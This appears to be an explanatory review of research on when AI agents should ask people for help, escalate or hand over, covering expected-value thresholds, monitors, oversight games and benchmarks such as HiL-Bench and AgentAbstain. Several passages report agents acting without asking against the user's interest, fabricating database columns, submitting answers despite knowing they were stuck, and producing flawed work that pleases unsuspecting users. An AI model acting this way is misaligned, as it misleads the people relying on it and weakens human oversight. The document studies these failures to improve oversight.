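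Experts did much better than novices in sessions that ran into trouble, which are the closest the data comes to showing a person rescuing an agent. Novices also abandoned sessions more often. People who don't know what to try next may leave, so an operator's knowledge may also affect whether they are available to help.

But the same model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success, even if the code is no better. A session that goes badly because of the agent's mistakes may also make its user look confused. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic logs. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The expertise ratings can't be checked this way, because logs don't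 record how much a user knows.

The measure of success could also count flawed work as a verified success. A flawed model like those in Ma and colleagues' study can run without errors, report high accuracy and please an unsuspecting user. This may help explain why experts succeeded more often in Anthropic's data but finished less of the assignment in Ma and colleagues' study, where the experts who checked their work carefully got less done as a result.

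The data are also observational, so experts may choose tasks that suit the agent, even within the same broad category. Nobody ran the agent alone on the same tasks, so the study cannot measure a rescue rate. Some of the experts' advantage may come from a better first message rather than from help during the task. The agent took about 12 actions per message in expert sessions, compared with about five in novice sessions, which is consistent with experts giving instructions that the agent can follow for longer without help.

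### Whether an agent can make a novice useful

A novice might not need to know much if the agent can explain its work and ask for exactly the information it lacks. This is most plausible when the agent needs facts about the person's own situation. For example, a dispatcher who knows nothing about optimisation can still say when vehicle 1 has to be back. The agent supplies the expertise by choosing what to ask, but Ask2Decide suggests that current agents choose poorly.

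It is harder to teach a novice enough to correct the agent. In Ma and colleagues' study, a designer with little data-science experience spent the session asking the agent about concepts, but built almost nothing and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Two other novices had agents review the work and completed the whole assignment, but neither discovered that their model was meaningless. Having the agent ask the novice questions may not solve this, because an agent that knew which question would expose its mistake could often fix the mistake without asking.

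The need for judgment is growing as people use AI for work they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described such work. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people who may be new to the subject have to judge it.

Longer or better-designed teaching can work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with 968 participants who practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. Results seem more mixed in ordinary chats, where Shao and colleagues found active teaching in 67% of conversations but concluded that people benefited unevenly. If Anthropic's figures are right and most of the benefit comes with an intermediate level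 of knowledge, training operators may be feasible but will probably take more than one session with the agent.

### Whether relying on agents erodes the skill to help them

Relying on AI could also make operators less able to help over time. Experienced workers may lose skills they no longer practise, and beginners may never learn them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, the doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

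Most of the experiments concern learners. Fan reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions had no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI.

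The effect can also be positive. Contractor and Reyes, also in Fan's review, found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had the assistant write text lost them. Fan concludes that the outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the assistant does the thinking, and that the evidence does not yet support a claim about the whole population.

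This pattern is hard to interpret because people choose how to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, participants who requested AI help did worse once it was removed, but weaker solvers may also have been more likely to request help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of elite contests, who may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

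Maier and colleagues tested a way to limit the damage without restricting the AI. Their experiment had 704 participants, most of whom practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by about 50%. Awarding more points for working with less help had no detectable effect.

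Agent software could give operators similar feedback, but working with fractions is very different from supervising an agent. These studies also measured whether people could do a task alone, not whether they could catch an agent's mistake. A person can have one ability without the other. Ma and colleagues used an assignment designed for hiring data scientists, and only two of the five participating data scientists noticed or avoided its central flaw.

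## How to decide when an agent should ask or hand over

Even a knowledgeable operator can help only if brought in at the right moment. At each step of a task, an agent can continue alone, ask for help and then continue, hand over to a person, or stop. For example, an airline agent that is unsure whether a ticket allows changes could rebook the flight anyway, ask a colleague what the fare rule means, transfer the customer, or leave the booking as it is.

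### The basic rule

Let *p* be the agent's chance of success alone and *q* its chance with help. (In the earlier formula from Vasudev and colleagues, *p* was the failure rate.) Let *V* be the value of success, *L* the loss from failure, and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. Then:

value of continuing = *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

value of asking = *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

Asking is better than continuing when the second value exceeds the first, which simplifies to:

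(*q* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*

The stakes are *V* + *L* because help that turns a failure into a success gains *V* and avoids *L*. By the same rule, the agent should ask when its own chance of success, *p*, is below *q* − *c*/(*V* + *L*).

Suppose a correct booking has a value of 100, a wrong one −400, and asking a question −20. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with help, it should ask whenever *p*, its chance of succeeding without help, is below 0.9 − 20/500, or 0.86. If the helper is less able and the agent succeeds only 70% of the time with help, the threshold falls to 0.66.

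Asking for help can be better than continuing alone and still be a bad choice. The table compares the options for an agent that has a 60% chance of succeeding on its own.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue alone | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 | −100 |
| Ask a less able helper (*q* = 0.7) | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 − 20 | −70 |
| Stop, with nothing gained or lost | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an able helper (*q* = 0.9) | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 − 20 | 30 |
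| Hand over to someone who succeeds 95% of the time, at a cost of 40 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 − 40 | 35 |

If only the less able helper is available, the agent should stop unless the loss from stopping would be large enough to make that helper worth asking. Stopping usually causes some loss, as when a traveller must fly tomorrow and nobody changes the booking.

With these stakes, overestimating *p* does far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. Since 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.86, the agent continues alone and gives up an expected gain of (0.9 − 0.6) × 500 − 20 = 130. The opposite mistake, an estimate of 0.6 when the truth is 0.9, leads to a needless question and a loss of 20.

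Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high. Horvitz set the threshold for acting at the probability where acting and not acting have equal expected benefits, and argued that a program should consider how much a needless interruption would bother the user. Interruptions bother people more when they are busy, so a program may do better to hold its question until the user is less busy.

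DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar threshold for language models. Their tasks ask a model to predict a human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, so the person is right by definition and *q* is 1. The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error). If asking costs 20 and an error costs 500, the threshold is 0.96. They also prove that if the model consistently overestimates or underestimates its chance of being right, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

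### The value of waiting

The basic rule compares asking now with never asking, but an agent can also work a little longer and then decide. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9. Asking now is worth 30, and finishing alone is worth 0. One more step, such as opening the fare rules, would show whether the case is easy (a two-thirds chance, with *p* = 0.95) or hard (a one-third chance, with *p* = 0.5). The agent would finish an easy case alone, which is worth 75, and ask about a hard one, which is worth 30. Taking that step first is therefore worth 60 on average, twice as much as asking now.

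Mathematicians call this kind of choice an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small model that can hand its task to a stronger model at any point while writing an answer. The small model's software keeps a running estimate of the model's chance of success, which it has learned to make from past attempts with known outcomes.

In Shaikh's simulation, an answer took 40 steps, the small model was right 60% of the time, and the stronger one was right 90% of the time. A rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of the tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. The optimal rule handed over 40% of the tasks, used less computing, and got 96.0% of the answers right. Before the last step, it handed over a task only when the estimated chance of success fell to between 2% and 8%. At the last step,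 when there was nothing more to learn, that threshold rose to 75%. The two models together outperformed the stronger model alone only because the simulation made the stronger model equally reliable on easy and hard tasks.

Waiting helped because each step cost very little. When Shaikh made each step cost ten times as much, the best policy was to hand over almost immediately. Waiting is also a mistake if the next step could do irreversible damage.

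A test with real models supports part of this picture. Shaikh used two programming models of different sizes on 257 coding problems. The smaller solved 62.3% and the larger 80.9%. The running estimate's score for separating future successes from failures rose from 0.51 early in an answer, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.76 by the end, so waiting did improve the estimate. The system handed 37% of the problems to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, and raised the success rate to 74.7%. It used a fixed threshold, so the test does not show how much the optimal schedule would add.

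The same test shows why *q* has to be estimated for the task at hand. The larger model solved 81% of problems overall, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the smaller model had failed. Problems that are hard for an agent tend to be hard for its helper too, so the helper's average success rate can overstate its chance of solving the problems it is handed.

### One person and many agents

The cost of a question also depends on whether other agents are waiting for the same person. If answering one agent delays another whose work is urgent, a question that takes 20 worth of the person's time might cost 60 once the delay is included, which would lower the threshold in the booking example from 0.86 to 0.78. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are scarce.

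Wang and colleagues model several agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't require it, or wait. It can also submit a question at any time. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, notifications and answers.

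Even with a single agent, when to ask depends on what other work the agent has, as well as on its uncertainty. An agent with nothing else to do may do best to search first, because waiting for a reply would waste its time. If it still has prices to compare, it may do better to ask immediately and work while it waits. In one example, adding a single unit of such work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, though the agent behaved optimally in both cases. An agent that asks more often is therefore not necessarily worse.

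When an agent should ask also depends on the penalty for notifying the person. In another example, where each period of delay has a penalty of 1, an agent with no other work asks immediately if the notification penalty is 1.5 or less. It asks after one failed search if the notification penalty is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

When one person answers questions from several agents, a new task can change the best order for answering them. Suppose task A is urgent, but its missing fact is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its fact probably isn't there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A method that scores each question separately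 can't get both cases right.

An exact solution must consider every combination of tasks, and large groups have too many combinations to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first solves each task as if that task had a person to itself, then solves each pair of tasks as if the two shared a person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's "price" of attention. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait for help, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2 if each period of delay costs it 1. The policy estimates the total future cost by adding the single-task costs and all the pairwise prices, and in each period it chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

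They compared it with four other policies on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, for which they could also compute the optimum.

| Policy | How it works | Average cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | Counts the delay that each question causes other agents | 0.07% |
| Singleton | The same calculation without the pairwise prices | 1.24% |
| Always Ask | Never searches; asks about the most urgent task first | 30.9% |
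| Search Once Then Ask | Finishes other work, searches once, then asks | 43.1% |
| Random-order Ask | Never searches; asks in random order | 58.8% |

For small groups, even the singleton policy comes close to the optimum, so most of the benefit comes from simply weighing searching against asking. Counting the delay to others becomes more valuable as the group grows. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was on average 12.1% lower than the singleton policy's.

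Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a program in place of the person. When searching was expensive and the person was always available, the pairwise policy, the singleton policy and Always Ask cost exactly the same. When searching was still expensive but the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the singleton policy. That average comes from only ten groups, whose results varied widely, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts.

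The model leaves out the risk of acting wrongly, which is central to the basic rule. Its agents never act on a guess and every answer they get is correct, so delay is their only possible failure. A complete policy would combine the rule and the model, using *p* and *q* to determine how much a question is worth and the state of the queue to determine how much delay it would cause.

### When the agent gains from acting alone

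The rule also assumes that the agent weighs outcomes and questions as the person would. Suppose an agent's training rewards success (100) and penalises questions (20), but ignores the 400 that the customer loses from a failure. With *q* = 0.9, the agent will ask only when (0.9 − *p*) × 100 exceeds 20, or when *p* is below 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.86, it will continue even though asking would be better for the customer. At *p* = 0.75, this leaves the customer worse off by an expected 55. Better estimates of *p* wouldn't help, because the agent applies the wrong threshold.

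*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines when an agent's interest in acting alone is harmless. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead whatever the person chooses, which represents situations where forced intervention is impossible or too expensive.

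Under two assumptions, if an agent gains by switching from asking to acting without asking at some point, the switch provably cannot make the person worse off. The first assumption is that the agent's and the person's total values each consist of a shared part plus a separate term that depends only on the other's behaviour. The second is that the person's separate term does not fall when the agent asks less, which rules out a person who benefits simply from being asked.

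In the proof, the person's behaviour stays the same when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the agent's separate term is also unchanged. If the agent gains from the switch, the common part must have risen. The person receives the same increase and, by the second assumption, loses nothing elsewhere.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players an identical reward that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. The agent that ignores the customer's 400 breaks the first assumption.

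Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the person's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight players give each step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so even a small conflict of interest could still cause a large loss over a long task.

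An overseer can make an agent safer without being better at the task. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to cross a grid and then put lava on its route. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The share of runs with a violation fell from about 15% to zero. The agent eventually asked, and the overseer oversaw, on about 28% of steps.

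In the other experiment, language models handled office and household requests, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the overseer. The experimenters had decided in advance which points were risky and based the penalties on them. This shows that agents can learn when to ask if someone supplies the right penalties, but finding those penalties is much of the difficulty in real work.

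### Mechanisms for deciding

Few working systems calculate the basic rule explicitly. Most use one or more of six mechanisms that each replace part of the calculation with something easier to obtain.

| Mechanism | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions that need approval | Advance knowledge of which actions are dangerous | Misses dangers that nobody listed; interrupts for routine actions |
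| Failure counter | A visible sign that an attempt has failed | Never reacts to a wrong result that looks finished |
| Confidence threshold | A good estimate of *p*, and the costs | Lets confident mistakes through |
| Conformal prediction | Solved examples from the same kind of situation, and a reliable helper | Loses its guarantee when the situations change |
| Learned deferral | Training cases that show when asking was right | May learn a habit that doesn't fit new tasks or costs |
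| Separate monitor | Access to the agent's work and the ability to judge it | Shares the agent's blind spots, or raises alarms that don't help |

**Fixed lists** of actions that need approval, such as the airline's rule that a customer must say "yes" to every change, don't rely on an estimate of the agent's ability, so an overconfident agent still has to ask. Under the basic rule, if approval raises the chance of a correct action only from 99% to 99.5%, an interruption that costs 20 is worthwhile only when the stakes exceed 4,000. A payment or a deletion might therefore belong on the list, but a command that displays file names would not.

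**Failure counters** trigger a request for help after repeated failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* counts a failure each time its Minecraft agent runs out of steps on a sub-task, and calls an expert after more than three failures in a row. On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with this help, which took up 6.3% of the total time. The right limit depends on the task. For the stone pickaxe, the limit could be no higher than three, but the agent still made a wooden sword every time with a limit of five. A counter also gives every failure the same weight, although a failed payment may do harm that a failed search does not.

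**Confidence thresholds** are closest to the basic rule, but if a developer leaves the threshold to the model, it may fall almost anywhere. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

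Telling models the penalties for errors and for escalating helped some more than others. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, a model should have escalated if its chance of being right was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time without being told the penalties and 75.8% when told, or 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, barely improved until it had both the penalties and time to reason.

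**Conformal prediction** is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guaranteed success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, the robot should ask which one, particularly if one of them is metal. KnowNo decides as follows:

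1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, people label the correct option in 400 example situations. For each one, the software records 1 minus the model's score for the correct option, which is high when the model did badly.
3. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 15%. The software sorts the 400 recorded numbers from low to high and takes the one about 85% of the way up as a cut-off. (Ren and colleagues make a small correction for the limited number of examples.)
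4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option whose score is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, it keeps all those that score 0.3 or more.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If new situations resemble the examples, the correct option will be among those kept at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because the cut-off is based on how the model scored correct answers. With a worse model, more options remain and the system asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the system asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, and the plans met the target with both.

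Meeting the guarantee can require a lot of human help. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it needed a person in 92% of trials. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Because the guarantee is an average, a robot could meet its target overall while getting one rare type of instruction wrong nearly every time. The guarantee also does not distinguish between more and less serious errors, so a designer who considers putting metal in the microwave worse than choosing the wrong drawer has to set a separate target for each.

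**Learned deferral** trains a model to make the decision itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to get the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiply it by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in essentially every case, including on a type of task it had never seen. It had learned the arithmetic of the rule but not how to estimate *p*. When they removed the stated accuracy, it made up figures and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

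Shaikh argues against training a model to go straight from signals to a decision. If a developer keeps the estimate of success separate from the threshold, a change in costs requires only a new threshold, while a model trained on the old costs needs retraining. This objection applies less to the Qwen model, which received the costs in each question and coped with many different ones. But people can also inspect a separate estimate and check it against results.

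**A separate monitor** estimates the chance of failure from outside the agent. That estimate is not enough on its own, because the rule depends on the difference between *p* and *q*. In Vasudev and colleagues' study, the harmful critic estimated *p* well, but its warnings did not give the agent a higher *q*.

Developers can also combine mechanisms. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can lead the system to propose a handover to human staff, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. The rules use counters that track earlier clarifications and handover requests and reset when the subject changes. A word such as "agent" in a customer's message therefore doesn't trigger a transfer by itself. However, a customer who urgently needs a person may have to wait until the counters meet the conditions for a transfer.

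### Whether judging the need for help is circular

All of these mechanisms face a sceptical argument. An agent needs help because it lacks some competence, and recognising the need may take that same competence. If so, agents will fail to ask in exactly the cases where they should. The argument has four premises:

1. To ask at the right time, an agent must know whether it is likely to fail.
2. To know this, it must be able to tell whether its own work is right.
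3. Telling whether work is right takes the same competence as doing it.
4. When an agent needs help, it lacks that competence.

The third premise is false for many tasks. Proofs are usually easier to check than to find, and a program can test whether code runs. In the purchasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, no agent could work out the missing delivery limit by reasoning, but the agents recognised it in all 91 sets of documents that contained it and rejected all 276 sets that did not. Those documents were designed to make the answer clear, though. Checking is sometimes harder than finding an answer, as it was for the experts in Ma and colleagues' study who missed the flaw in their models.

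An agent may need help because it lacks a fact, but the fourth premise treats every need for help as a lack of skill. For example, if a customer's instruction fits two flights, the agent doesn't know which one the customer wants. It may still be able to see that both fit, since that takes only ordinary understanding of the request.

External signs of failure undermine the second premise. A Minecraft agent that tries to mine stone with its bare hands, unaware that it needs a pickaxe, still runs out of steps, and a step counter can detect this without any information about Minecraft. Conformal prediction avoids the premise in another way. KnowNo uses the model's record on 400 similar cases, for which people supplied the answers, in place of the agent's self-knowledge. It doesn't establish whether a particular plan is right.

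The first premise assumes that the agent must make the judgment itself, but the judgment can instead come from a fixed list, a monitor or a watching person. A defender of the argument can reply that this only moves the problem, since the monitor must then be competent. That competence may be of a different and easier kind, though, like that of the overseer who could recognise lava without knowing the route. The reply is stronger when the monitor is another language model, because it might share the agent's gaps and approve the same mistakes. In Shaikh's test, the larger model failed 44% of the problems that the smaller one had failed.

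The argument therefore holds only when a mistake looks like finished work, the solved examples include nothing similar, and the monitor would make the same mistake. The agent that couldn't read photographed bills and entered plausible amounts in a spreadsheet nearly meets these conditions. It produced no error message and no repeated attempts for a counter to detect. Requiring a person to compare every amount with the photograph would probably have caught the mistake, but that person would also have had to check all the amounts the agent had read correctly.

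## Whether agents recognise that they need help

A person can supply a fact that an agent lacks, but this helps only if the agent notices the fact is missing, asks for it specifically and uses the answer. Most benchmarks can't show whether agents do this, because they supply everything the agent needs and score only the result. If a detail is missing by accident, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asks.

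### Tasks with planted gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with missing information. It starts from 300 tasks that strong models could already do. Half are changes to large software projects, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database. Specialists then introduced three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all.

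In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. For example, one question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south of the state.

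The answers had to be practically impossible to guess. An exact timeout in milliseconds qualifies as a gap, but the usual number of retries after an error does not, because an experienced programmer would know it. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could read the database questions without opening them. Asking questions only at the start is therefore not enough.

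Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions: alone, with all the missing information in the first message, and with a tool for asking a person. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, stood in for the person and compared each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targeted one of the gaps, the tool returned the prepared answer. Otherwise it returned only "irrelevant question". A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

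| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Gaps found | Questions that hit a gap | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
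| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask for information than when it was given all of it. With the full-information score as the reference, being able to ask closed at most 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's capability gap on database tasks and 14% on software tasks. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 20% and 2%.

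The last column combines the two before it. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of a task's five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which would make asking too many questions look reasonable. Ask-F1 still gives all gaps and all questions equal weight, so a question about a payment counts the same as one about a file name.

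The agents' judgment looks worse when measured by pass rate than by recall, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four in 14% of single attempts and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. The second figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on database tasks. An agent can therefore notice most of what is missing and still fail most of the tasks. The GPT models had the simpler problem of asking too few questions. The tool fills at most one gap per question, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question in database tasks with about four gaps.

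### Three ways of failing to get help

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. In most of their failures, the GPT models formed a wrong belief early and worked from it with confidence. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist. The chance to ask for help barely changed how these models failed, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing.

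Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more but asked too broadly, and nearly two-thirds of its questions about databases were off target. With the ask tool, its most common error in using the other tools changed from never running the crucial query to running a wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, those in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That figure is weak evidence of how willing Claude is to ask for help, because it covers only 20 database failures from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. With the ask tool, the share was 40%, again of 20 failures, compared with 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31% for Gemini. Claude does seem to have been unusual in saying outright that a task was impossible. Several models noticed problems without reliably asking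 about them, so noticing and asking are evidently separate skills.

### Training a model to ask

The same team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. Each question that found a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

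In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of a model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. They report in a blog post about the work that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for software. The models also passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task improved asking on the other kind too, though by less, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of typical database questions.

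It is less clear that the model learned when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a question that finds none subtracts 0.1. A model that maximises this reward should ask whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A company whose staff are busy would want a higher threshold. Every training task also contained gaps, so the model never practised recognising when a request was complete.

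### How newer models score

The April results are already out of date. The paper's full list of results includes GPT-5.5, which found 55% of the gaps in software tasks, twice GPT-5.4's share, and passed 32% of those tasks instead of 1%. Scores have risen much further since then. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, showed these results in early December 2026:

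| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The leaderboard's score is unlabelled, but the numbers fit the pass rate over both kinds of task. Some of the rise must come from a change in the test or its setup, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% overall in the paper. But the score also doubled within the leaderboard, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The best models now do about as well when they have to ask for information as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it was given all of it (80% on average).

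At least one frontier model therefore now asks questions well enough to recover most of its performance on Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, and their conclusion that none does no longer holds there. Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol (32.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (35.3%) scored no higher than the models just before them. The ranking also leaves out how many questions the newer models asked, and a model that asked about everything could pass many tasks but be tiresome to work with.

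HiL-Bench also makes asking simpler than it is at work. The agent's instructions state that a knowledgeable person is available, and something is always missing, so the agent is always right to suspect a gap. The scripted helper answers at once and never gives a wrong or incomplete answer to a question it accepts, while the human operators in Ask2Decide often left out the fact that mattered. But the helper dismisses vague questions, whereas a colleague would probably ask what they mean. The score with all the information is also a high standard for an agent that has to ask, because it comes from an agent that never had to undo work based on a wrong assumption.

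### Knowing when not to act

A fairer test would include requests that the agent should simply carry out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests in 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. In one example, the agent has to write a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where it should stop, the file's label gives the year as 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

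An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped.

The two best models tied at just over 59% of pairs but made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90.5% of the time when it should have acted and 65.4% when it should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model better at stopping than at acting. By the decision rule, Gemini would be the better choice where mistakes do little harm, and Claude where one wrong action could do great damage.

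Models that completed the version of a task they should carry out were no more likely, and perhaps slightly less likely, to stop on the paired version where they should stop. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini had become better at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at stopping. Developers therefore can't count on general progress to teach models when to stop, though the newest models might do much better, as they do on HiL-Bench.

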